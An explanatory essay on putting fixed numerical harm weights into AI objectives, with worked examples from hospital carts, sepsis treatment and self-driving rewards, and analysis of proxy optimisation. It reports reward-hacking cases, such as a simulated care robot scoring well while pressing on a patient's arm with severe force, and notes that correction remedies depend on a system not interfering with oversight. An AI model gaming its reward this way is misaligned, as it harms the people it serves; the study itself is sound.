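# Fixed numerical values for human welfare in AI objectives, and how they hold up in new conditions

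## What it means to put a number on human welfare in an objective

Designers give many AI systems a formula, called the objective, and each system looks for the behaviour that makes the formula's value as high as possible. If the formula counts only speed, profit or finished deliveries, harm to people does not affect that value. A common remedy is to add a term that subtracts a fixed number of points for each collision, infection or death. How much protection that number gives depends on the rest of the formula, how the system acquires its behaviour, and the conditions it runs in.

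### A small example

Suppose a cart that carries medicines between hospital wards can go through a busy corridor, take a slower back route, or stay in its bay. The designer awards 10 points for a delivery through the corridor, 8 for one by the back route and none for staying put. These points are called rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that reinforcement learning relies on its user to define rewards meant to encourage the desired behaviour. The cart knocks someone over once in 100 trips through the corridor and once in 1,000 trips by the back route. The designer subtracts a fixed number of points, called the harm weight and written λ, for each person knocked over.

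No one can know in advance how a trip will end, so the system compares the expected value of each choice, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For the corridor, the expected value is 10 − λ/100.

| Expected value | λ = 100 | λ = 300 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy corridor | 9 | 7 | −90 |
| Back route | 7.9 | 7.7 | −2 |
| Stay in the bay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

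At a weight of 100 the cart uses the corridor, at 300 it goes round the back, and at 10,000 it never leaves its bay.

A rule for choosing an action in every situation ("corridor at night, back route in visiting hours") is a policy, and a system that searches for the actions that score highest is an optimiser. In reinforcement learning the search proceeds by trial and error, and the objective is the expected sum of the rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the objective as a function J that gives every policy a score and so ranks all of them. With a term for human welfare it takes this general form:

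$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{task reward} - \lambda \cdot \text{harm}\right]$$

Here π is the policy and the symbol E stands for the average over everything that may happen when the system follows it.

### Three ways a number enters

The simplest way to put a number on human welfare is to set a penalty for each harmful event. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most frequently used rewards in that field. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gives a simulated car 25 points for arriving and takes away 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. It also caps the risk the car may impose on road users. How often a penalty applies can matter as much as its size. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving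 with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a car loses 3.5 points for a collision and 0.75 for each time step off the road. The simulator removes a car once it has crashed, so the collision penalty applies only once, while the off-road penalty accumulates and exceeds the collision penalty after five time steps.

Medical systems often score the final outcome instead. The AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), its reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. Apart from discounting, this is the same as starting with 100 points and subtracting a harm weight of 200 for a death. The discount shrinks later rewards by one per cent per time step, so a death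 twenty steps away counts for about 82 per cent of an immediate one.

Another sepsis project used +15 for survival and −15 for death. Neither 15 nor 100 measures anything on its own. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so an objective that contains only survival has the same best policy at 15 as at 100. Size matters once the objective has a second term. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, added a 30-point penalty to the AI Clinician's objective for certain dangerous decisions, such as leaving a patient with very low blood pressure almost untreated. They found by trial and error that 30 was the amount needed to change the recommendations. A large reward can also outweigh the other terms. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*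 (2025) combined a reward of ±100 for survival or death with a reward for keeping patients within safe ranges, and the system's estimates of how well treatment was going had almost no correlation (0.04) with the safe-range reward.

A ratio between weights can also look stricter than it is. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) weights mortality ten times as heavily as pain, with both scaled from 0 to 1. Because the objective is an expected value, a one-in-ten chance of death counts as a tenth of a death, so sparing a patient the worst pain for the whole stay would offset a rise of ten percentage points in the risk of dying.

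The remaining way is to measure every outcome on one scale. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that decided each week which of 640 simulated Indian districts to lock down. Its formula combined deaths, infections and days of lockdown into a single score. In an average district of two million people, a week of lockdown counted as much as 0.15 deaths, so one death counted as much as about six and a half weeks of lockdown. The researchers stressed that users could change these weights. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026), a review of such systems, warns that a plain weighted sum of lives and livelihoods can keep the learning system from finding better compromises, especially if the weights are badly chosen.

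The currency can also be money. Knox and colleagues suggest it for driving, partly because governments already publish a "value of statistical life", which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was 11.6 million dollars. If a measure lowers the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death on average, and at that rate it is worth 116 dollars per person.

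### Why designers use a number at all

Almost every useful action carries some risk to someone, so although forbidding harm would be simpler than putting a number on it, a cart could comply only by staying in its bay. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a planning system for self-driving cars, subtracts one point for a collision but also rewards progress along the route, because a planner scored on collisions alone might avoid them by crawling. People weigh risk against benefit in a similar way when they refuse to drive in a snowstorm but drive to work on an ordinary morning.

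Leaving human welfare out of an objective also puts a number on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. In the notation above, a missing welfare term is a harm weight of zero.

One objection applies to any number a designer might put on human welfare. Using a number at all assumes the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) neither affirms nor refutes this claim, but works out the conditions a goal must meet for it to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude goals that treat two outcomes as incomparable, or two values as lacking a common measure. A single reward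 therefore cannot express the belief that no quantity of prompt deliveries can be set against an injury. This is a serious ethical objection, but it doesn't solve the designer's practical problem, because a delivery cart must still either set off or stay, and whoever builds it decides whether the delivery is worth the risk.

### Intended behaviour

We judge a number by whether it leads to intended behaviour, meaning behaviour the designer would endorse after seeing it and its consequences. The test comes after the behaviour because nobody can list every case in advance. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar standard for an office-cleaning robot, based on how pleased the user would be after spending several hours inspecting the result.

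Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between what the designer wants, what the designer writes down and what the system does once in use. For example, a designer may want a robot to move a mug without breaking anything, and write a formula that rewards keeping away from other objects and penalises slowness. What the designer wants is the true objective, whether or not anyone can express it as a formula. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the true objective and the written formula.

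The standard is modest, because behaviour can be what the designer intended and still be wrong. A malicious or careless designer may endorse behaviour that injures people. Knox and colleagues add that passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators have different interests in how a car drives.

### Four kinds of new condition

Designers commonly choose a weight by trial and error. Of the driving projects that Knox and colleagues reviewed, all eight that disclosed how they chose their rewards had adjusted them this way until the system drove satisfactorily. Such testing supports a number only for the conditions tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people design or train a system and those it meets in use. For a fixed number, it helps to distinguish four kinds of change.

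The cart may meet unfamiliar inputs, such as a patient on crutches or a visitor asleep on the floor. A given collision would do the same damage as before, but the cart's estimates of the risk may be far off. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which performs poorly on noisy ones but often remains highly confident. When only the mix of inputs changes, and the probability of each outcome given an input stays the same, the change is called covariate shift.

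The effects of an action can also change while the inputs look familiar. Suppose someone waxes the floors, stopping distances grow, and both routes become five times as dangerous. With a harm weight of 100, the corridor is now worth 5 and the back route 7.5. An optimiser with up-to-date risk estimates switches to the back route without anyone changing the weight, which is an advantage of a fixed weight, but one with the old estimates keeps using the corridor. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a sepsis project that penalised any rise in a patient's predicted chance of death. The predictions were based on patients treated by doctors, and a system that treats patients differently changes the risk those predictions were meant to estimate.

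New actions raise a different problem. For example, a software update may let the cart open fire doors. The cart's designer compared routes and never considered how an open fire door could endanger a ward.

The optimiser can also become stronger while the hospital stays the same. A planner that compares millions of manoeuvres is more likely than one that compares three routes to find some that the formula scores differently than the designer would. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) treats both finer control over actions and larger models as forms of greater optimisation power. This section separates the two because a designer can withhold an action from a system without weakening its search.

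### Three places where failure can enter

If the cart injures more people than its designer would accept, the number may be wrong. For example, the designer may have written 100 but would have wanted 300 after seeing the results. Pan and colleagues use the term "misweighting" for a formula that covers the right concerns but assigns them the wrong relative importance.

The formula may also count the wrong thing. If it defines harm as contact with the cart's bumper, a patient who jumps aside and breaks a hip adds nothing to the total. Bumper contact is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for injury. Changing λ won't help, because λ multiplies a recorded harm of zero. Pan and colleagues distinguish two versions of this error. A formula can use a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or it can measure too small an area, as when a city monitors traffic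 only on its highways and pushes congestion into side streets.

The trained system may also fail to pursue a formula that is right in every respect. Training may have been too short or the data too limited. In goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues some other goal that happened to match the intended one during training. Ji, Qiu and colleagues note in *AI Alignment* (2023) that this can happen even when the reward is perfectly specified.

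These distinctions grew out of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sorted accidents by where the process had gone wrong: the objective is wrong, the objective is correct but impractical to evaluate often, or the objective is correct but the system serves it badly because of poor training data or an inadequate model. The paper's best-known example is a robot that knocks over a vase in its path. A penalty for breaking the vase solves that case, but no designer can list everything else in an office that the robot might break. The paper put a wrong number and a wrong quantity under the same heading. Its account of training failures dealt mainly with bad decisions from insufficient data, and Ji and colleagues credit the idea of a system that learns a different goal altogether to work from 2022.

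The cart's behaviour alone does not show which fault is present. To narrow it down, Knox and colleagues propose computing the written objective for the run that went badly and for the same run changed only enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the harmful version scores higher, the formula is at fault. If it scores lower, the training is the more likely cause. For risky choices, the comparison has to use averages over many runs, since a sound policy can turn out badly by chance. When the formula is at fault, the designer can raise λ and score both versions again. If the order changes, λ was too low. If the order stays the same however high λ goes, the formula was not counting the harm at all.

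## How the number trades human harm against other goals

### The risk threshold

A finite harm weight sets an exchange rate between harm and everything else in the objective, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Suppose an action earns B extra points on average and adds p to the probability that someone dies, compared with doing nothing. If each death costs λ points, the action changes the value of the objective by

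$$\Delta J = B - \lambda p$$

An optimiser takes the action whenever B is greater than λp, which is the same as saying whenever p is below B/λ.

Even with a weight of λ = 1,000,000 on a human death, other benefits can outweigh the harm. A benefit of 2 points outweighs an added risk of death of just under 2 in a million, a benefit of 2,000 points outweighs a risk of just under 2 in a thousand, and a benefit of more than a million points outweighs a certain death. Raising λ tenfold cuts the risk that a given benefit can outweigh to a tenth, but not to zero. Only an infinite weight would reduce it to zero, and that brings other problems.

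The risk a system will take therefore depends on the benefits it can gain as well as on the harm weight. Suppose the hospital starts using its medicine cart for transplant organs and credits each delivery with 2,000 points instead of 2. The objective now lets the cart take a thousand times the risk to people in the corridors, although the harm weight hasn't changed. Small risks also add up. A million trips, each with a 2 in a million chance of killing someone, will kill two people on average, and the total score will still rise if each trip earns slightly more than 2 points.

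Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reproduces a table from a Google patent that puts human harm and other goals on one numerical scale. A self-driving car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic lights, and it could move into the left lane for a better view. The table gives each possible bad outcome a magnitude and multiplies it by the outcome's probability to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing information from a camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent, which also gives 1. If the car plans to turn right at the lights, moving left is certain to interfere with the turn, which gives a penalty of 50. Few readers would notice, without dividing 50 by 100,000, that this makes protecting the planned turn worth a 1-in-2,000 chance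 of hitting a pedestrian. Goodall notes that the magnitudes are only examples.

### Where the numbers come from

Governments have published prices for risks to life for decades, mainly to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which works out to $142 for removing a one-in-100,000 risk of death.

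The department adjusts the figure for inflation and rising incomes. It began at 2.5 million dollars in 1993, according to Gribbin's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008), and had reached 9.1 million by 2012. If a designer had fixed λ at the 2012 value and priced everything else in current dollars, by 2025 the system would accept 56 per cent more risk of death per dollar of benefit than the department's own figure implies.

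Official prices also exist for some of the goods weighed against human harm, such as travel time. Goodall reports that in 2015 the department recommended values of 9.4 million dollars for preventing a death and 13.30 dollars for saving one person an hour of travel. At those values, an hour saved is worth an added risk of death of about 1.4 in a million. A designer who uses both figures gets an exchange rate with some public reasoning behind it, which most harm weights lack.

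The figure comes from evidence about small risks spread over many people, but a harm weight also applies it to far larger risks. Someone who pays $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $14.2 million. Goodall notes that most people do not consult the value of a statistical life before deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. He suggests that the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. An ordinary reward can't do this because the expected penalty is proportional to the probability of death, so a certain death always counts exactly a million times as much as a one-in-a-million risk. To follow Goodall's suggestion, a designer would have to make the penalty itself depend on the system's estimate of the risk.

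Very large harms raise a similar difficulty. Goodall gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01 per cent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is one death, so a fixed weight per death treats this risk the same as one certain death. We can learn little about whether people would also treat them the same from what they will pay for slightly safer cars.

A single value for human harm also doesn't settle who should bear the risk. Goodall describes a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, this would shift some crashes from truck drivers to people in small cars, without anyone's consent. Regulators have also argued about valuing some lives more than others. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance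 in 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, and withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A footnote to a notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. If a designer had copied the agency's figures into an AI objective when the guidance was adopted, they would have been out of date in less than two years.

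### How much risk published driving rewards allow

Research on self-driving cars gives the clearest record of how much weight designers in practice give human harm relative to other goals. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. They had to write to the researchers for many of the details, because only one of the ten papers fully described the problem its system was meant to solve.

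Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so a sound objective should score it higher. The team could estimate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

The table gives the scores for two of those seven and for one reward function that passed. The two that failed are the original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and the reward for CIRL, a system that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of human drivers. The one that passed comes from a system for crossing intersections where other vehicles may be hidden from view.

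| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Intersections (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. The car also gains a point for each kilometre per hour of speed, ten times a second. At 60 km/h it gains 600 points a second, so it makes up the penalty in a sixth of a second of driving. The penalty for a full second in the oncoming lane is 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

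The intersection system passes this test, so Knox and colleagues put a harder question to it: how likely must a crash be before driving and staying parked score the same? They call the answer the indifference point. Writing G for the score of a drive and p for the probability of a crash, the condition is

$$G_{\text{parked}} = (1-p)\,G_{\text{safe}} + p\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

and solving for p gives

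$$p = \frac{G_{\text{safe}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{safe}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

This is the threshold B/λ again. The numerator is how much more a safe arrival scores than staying parked, and the denominator is how much less a crash scores than a safe arrival. For the intersection system, the threshold is 1.8/10.9, or about 0.165, so driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six.

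Nearly half of that benefit of 1.8 comes from saving time. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, so it loses 1 point if it waits until a 20-second limit runs out, but only 0.2 if it crosses in four seconds. When the view is blocked, the limit is 60 seconds, and the car loses 3 points by waiting. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, the indifference point rises to about 35 per cent. The objective therefore permits about twice the crash risk when the view is blocked, with the collision penalty unchanged at 10.

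Knox and colleagues converted these probabilities into distances and compared them with the records of human drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. The strictest, from a system called LeTS-Drive, scores driving and parking equally at one crash per 1.02 kilometres, about 2,000 times the crash rate the team estimated for those drivers. The seven that failed the simpler test have no such limit, since they score driving above parking even when every trip ends in a crash halfway.

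The comparison is rough. The team had to assume trip lengths and speeds, and it estimated the drunk teenagers' crash rate by multiplying the rate for their age group by 37. The human figures count only crashes reported to the police, whereas a simulator may count any contact. One of the nine systems played a racing game, which doesn't call for safe driving. But the gap is 2,000-fold, so the estimates could be far off and still leave a large gap, and correcting them would not fix a reward function that ranks a drive sure to end in a crash above leaving the car parked.

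### Why designers keep the penalty low

One practical argument for small collision penalties is that a system that learns by trial and error drives badly at first. If the penalty is too large, the system correctly learns that driving isn't worth the risk, stops moving, and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

A beginner that crashes on half its trips will keep driving only if λ is less than 2B. Because λ is fixed, it stays that low once the beginner becomes an expert, so the expert could still crash on half its trips and score better than if it stayed parked.

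Knox and colleagues reply that the designer's view of an acceptable crash rate should not depend on the learner's current skill, even though the penalty the learner can cope with does. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low collision weight and raising it in stages to its true value. Either way, the final objective would be the one the designer endorses. In 2021 they listed a practical demonstration as future work.

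In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) cite that paper on the difficulty of designing driving rewards but take a different approach. Their car earns up to 100 points in proportion to the share of the route it completes. A collision ends the drive and subtracts one point. They keep this penalty small so that the learner does not lose by starting to drive. A car that crashes halfway scores 49, while a parked car scores 0, so the reward fails the simplest test that Knox and colleagues proposed.

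Even so, CaRL had far fewer collisions than Roach, an earlier system that the team retrained for comparison. On the benchmark's scale, collisions with pedestrians fell from 0.45 to 0.01 and collisions with vehicles from 2.42 to 0.36. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the points for the rest of the route. A crash at the start loses about 100 points, while one in the last hundredth of the route loses 2 at most. When there is a safe way through, careful driving therefore earns more points because the car completes the route.

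This result limits what we can conclude from the parked-car test. A reward function can fail the test and still train a comparatively careful driver. The failure matters when there is no safe way to drive, for example on black ice or with a damaged sensor. A person can decide not to drive in those conditions, but CaRL's reward gives the car no reason to stay parked, since even a drive certain to end in a crash halfway scores 49 points more than not moving.

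### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers include some new ideas but show no general trend towards stricter exchange rates. The table gives the indifference point for three objectives. It counts only the points for arriving and for a collision, and assigns zero to a parked car. One objective is from Li and Okhrin's system, discussed earlier, in which the penalty depends on who is hit. The other two are from *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026).

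| Objective | Arrival | Collision | Crash risk at which driving and parking score the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Okhrin (pedestrian or cyclist) | 25 | −15 | 62.5% |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 66.7% |
| *Dreaming Across Towns* | 200 | −500 | 28.6% |

Other terms in the full objectives can outweigh the collision penalty. In *Dreaming Across Towns* the car can earn up to 25 points for progress at each control step, so twenty steps of maximum progress would cancel the 500-point penalty. Li and Okhrin also limit the risk their car may impose, so its reward is not the only safeguard.

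*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a car one point for reaching its goal, subtracts 0.75 for each collision, and lets the drive continue afterwards. A car that hits something once and then arrives finishes with 0.25, more than it would get for staying where it was. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) describes a much larger collision penalty, usually "a large negative number, like -3000". Whether that penalty is strict depends on how many points a car collects for each time step without a collision.

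*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) comes closer to what Knox and colleagues asked for. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and any collision sets the score for its stretch to −5, whatever progress the car made. A parked car makes no progress and scores about zero, so within a stretch parking scores higher than crashing. But the rule does not cancel points from earlier stretches, so a long drive that has already earned more than 5 points can end in a crash and still have a positive total.

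Some researchers no longer fix the weight during training. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, fill a simulated city with cars and give each a random collision weight between 0 and 1. Each car receives its weight as an input, so some learn to prioritize avoiding collisions over almost everything else, while others largely ignore collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does the same with weights from 0 to 3. An operator can then choose a cautious setting after training, which is an advantage over a weight fixed in advance.

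Even the maximum weight gives a modest penalty for collisions. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 points for each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart. At that weight, a collision at 50 km/h deducts about 2.4 points, equal to roughly 48 seconds of normal driving, and the car also loses any points it would have earned afterwards. An operator who wants a larger penalty would have to use a weight that the system was never trained on.

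*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a better test, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a person's. This extends the comparison of a crash with a parked car to many possible drives. The test depends on people's stated preferences reflecting what they believe.

### Tuning by trial and error

The tuning by hand that all eight teams described to Knox and colleagues also happens outside driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92 per cent of the 24 practitioners surveyed reported using trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

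Trial and error can hide a bad exchange rate. When a designer raises a penalty until the collisions stop, the tests show only that the penalty is large enough for the benefits and risks they included, not for larger benefits. A weight of 1,000,000 may look safe as long as no shortcut is worth more than 2 points, so the cart's designer would not notice the problem until the organ deliveries began.

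Booth and colleagues demonstrated the problem by asking 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature was supposed to eat as often as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Each participant chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The numbers had to work wherever the food and water were.

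When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47 per cent did when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave half a point for each step the creature spent hungry but not thirsty, and a full point when it was neither. These values made going to eat the best policy when the food was close by. When the food was far away, the same values meant that the creature lost more reward by walking than it gained by eating, so the best policy was to stay by the water and remain hungry.

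The interviews suggest a cause. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate over time, although the system maximises the accumulated total. It is easy to make the same mistake with a collision penalty, which can be much larger than the reward for one moment of driving but much smaller than the total reward for a whole trip.

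How well a reward function works can also depend on the learning algorithm used to test it. The study compared 5,196 reward functions under different settings of one algorithm, and the ranking under one setting barely predicted the ranking under another. One reward function scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Replacing the algorithm can therefore undo a designer's tuning even if the road, the car and the penalty stay the same. The study used one-hour sessions, mostly with students, and a toy problem in which a creature moves on a grid of at most 36 squares, so its percentages may not carry over to professional teams. But a self-driving car meets far more varied conditions than that creature does.

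Designers also cannot easily guess which untested conditions will cause trouble. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for situations likely to expose a flaw in a driving reward. In one situation it found, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Such situations had scored as easy on standard measures of difficulty.

Designers still often set penalties by trial and error in 2026. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports choosing penalties of 10 for unsafe behaviour and 50 for severe violations "after empirical fine-tuning". Language models now do some of the tuning. In *LearningFlow* (2025), a language model proposes and revises the terms of a driving reward, and recommends a collision penalty "substantial enough to discourage risky maneuvers". This recommendation doesn't specify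 how much risk is acceptable for a given amount of progress.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six methods that automate the whole cycle of reward design. A language model writes several reward formulas, a learner trains on each, and the model revises the most successful ones. The formulas are mostly weighted sums, and the researchers found that later rounds mainly adjust the weights, much as a human designer would. In one simulated care task, a robot that scratched a patient's itch earned at least 75 per cent of the available reward, but recordings showed it at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

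## When the quantity counted is only a stand-in for welfare

The itch-scratching robot could earn most of its reward while hurting the patient because reward and comfort are different quantities. Harm weights have the same problem. Each one multiplies something that a person or a sensor can record, such as deaths in hospital, reported injuries or answers to a questionnaire about happiness. Anything unrecorded has a weight of zero, as it did for the hospital cart that counted only contact with its bumper. An optimiser will therefore sacrifice something unrecorded whenever doing so improves the recorded quantities.

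### A hospital with 100 nursing hours

Suppose a hospital has 100 nursing hours a day to divide between preventing falls and relieving pain. Staff log every fall but keep no record of pain, so the designer of the scheduling system gives it one point for each hour spent on preventing falls and none for pain relief. If x is the number of hours spent on falls and y the number spent on pain, let the patients' true welfare be

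$$U = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 100$$

The logarithms give each kind of care diminishing returns, so a tenth hour of pain relief does more good than a ninetieth.

| Hours on falls (the proxy score) | Hours on pain | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

If the hospital starts with 10 hours on falls, the scheduler raises welfare at first. Past the halfway point, each hour it moves raises the score but lowers welfare. In the last row, the patients get a total of 36 seconds of pain relief a day, and welfare falls without limit as that time approaches zero.

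Raising the weight on falls doesn't help, because the same schedule maximises both x and 1,000x. Giving pain relief slightly too little weight can be as bad as leaving it out. If the formula is x + 0.9y, an hour on falls always adds more to the score than an hour on pain, so the scheduler assigns all 100 hours to falls. With diminishing returns in the formula, the same error hardly matters. Maximising ln x + 0.9 ln y gives about 53 hours to falls and 47 to pain, and welfare stays at 7.8. Most of the driving penalties described earlier multiply a quantity by a fixed number, as the first formula does with 0.9y.

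### When leaving something out does unlimited damage

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when this happens in general. In their model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world. A shared constraint, like the 100 hours, limits how much of all the attributes the world can have at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy.

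If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise one that counts. The result need not be terrible. For example, if the law required at least 20 hours of pain relief, the scheduler would stop at 80 and 20, and welfare would be 7.4.

By the main theorem, optimising the proxy eventually takes the person below any given level of utility, however poor, if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum possible value, where how low depends on the given level of utility. The result holds whichever attributes the designer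 picks and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

The hospital meets both conditions. If welfare were x + y, every division of the 100 hours would be equally good, and ignoring pain would not reduce welfare. The damage comes from diminishing returns, or from each additional unit of the counted good taking more resources to produce than the last.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same thing eventually happens with every other pair of attributes.

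Optimising a flawed measure can still turn out well. In the comments on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about training AI on people's judgements, one reader describes a theorem that he and Drake Thomas proved. If a proxy equals true utility plus an unrelated error, and extreme values of utility are more common than extreme errors, then selecting ever harder for a high proxy score increases true utility without limit. Another reader objects that in most real cases the error is related to the utility. The theorem fits a hospital log that misses falls at random, but not the scheduler, whose score diverges from true welfare because hours spent on one kind of care are taken from the other.

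### Two remedies and their combination

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, in which the robot must hold constant every attribute that the proxy omits, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the hospital spends 30 hours on falls and 50 on pain and leaves 20 unused, the scheduler can safely put the spare hours into preventing falls. If it spends 10 on falls and 90 on pain, no hours are spare and the scheduler can do nothing, although moving 40 hours from pain to falls would help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard for the robot to avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed.

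The other remedy is for the person to check the world at regular intervals and either switch the robot off or give it a new proxy. Checking alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which takes from an omitted attribute only what it needs to raise a counted one. At each check, the proxy should consist of the J attributes for which a little more of the shared resource would add the most utility. Each round then improves the world, as long as the robot changes it slowly compared with the time between checks. In the hospital, this means rewarding hours spent on falls until the split reaches 50/50, then stopping.

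Neither remedy alone guarantees the best possible outcome, but combining them does if, in each round, the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and least and the robot does not change the rest. This requires the person to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those never written down because they were too numerous or too hard to measure. The robot must also not interfere with attempts to correct it.

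### When the formula rewards a step towards the goal

Adding more measurements can also cause trouble if some of them measure steps towards welfare rather than welfare itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant can't tell from this choice alone whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy. It should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

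The model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns nothing. It occasionally reaches an intermediate state, where it loses one point per turn and can move on to the goal, which earns a large reward and sends it back to the start. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the chance of leaving the common state is one in 1,000 per turn. A full circuit then takes 1,002 turns on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.1 per turn.

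Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1. An agent that stays there collects 5 points every turn, while one that completes the circuit collects 105 points in about 1,002 turns. The best policy under the mistaken formula is therefore to stay put. Under the true reward, that policy loses a point every turn, the worst average possible in the model. Any mistaken reward above a tenth of a point would have the same effect.

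Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about proxies that blend the reward of a state with its value, meaning the rewards likely to follow from it. However small the share of value in the blend, the worst policy scores highest on the proxy if the reward at the goal is large enough and the wait to return there is long enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 1.1 per cent is enough. The problem arises when the agent cannot reach the rewarding states often but can linger in a promising state that gives little or no reward itself.

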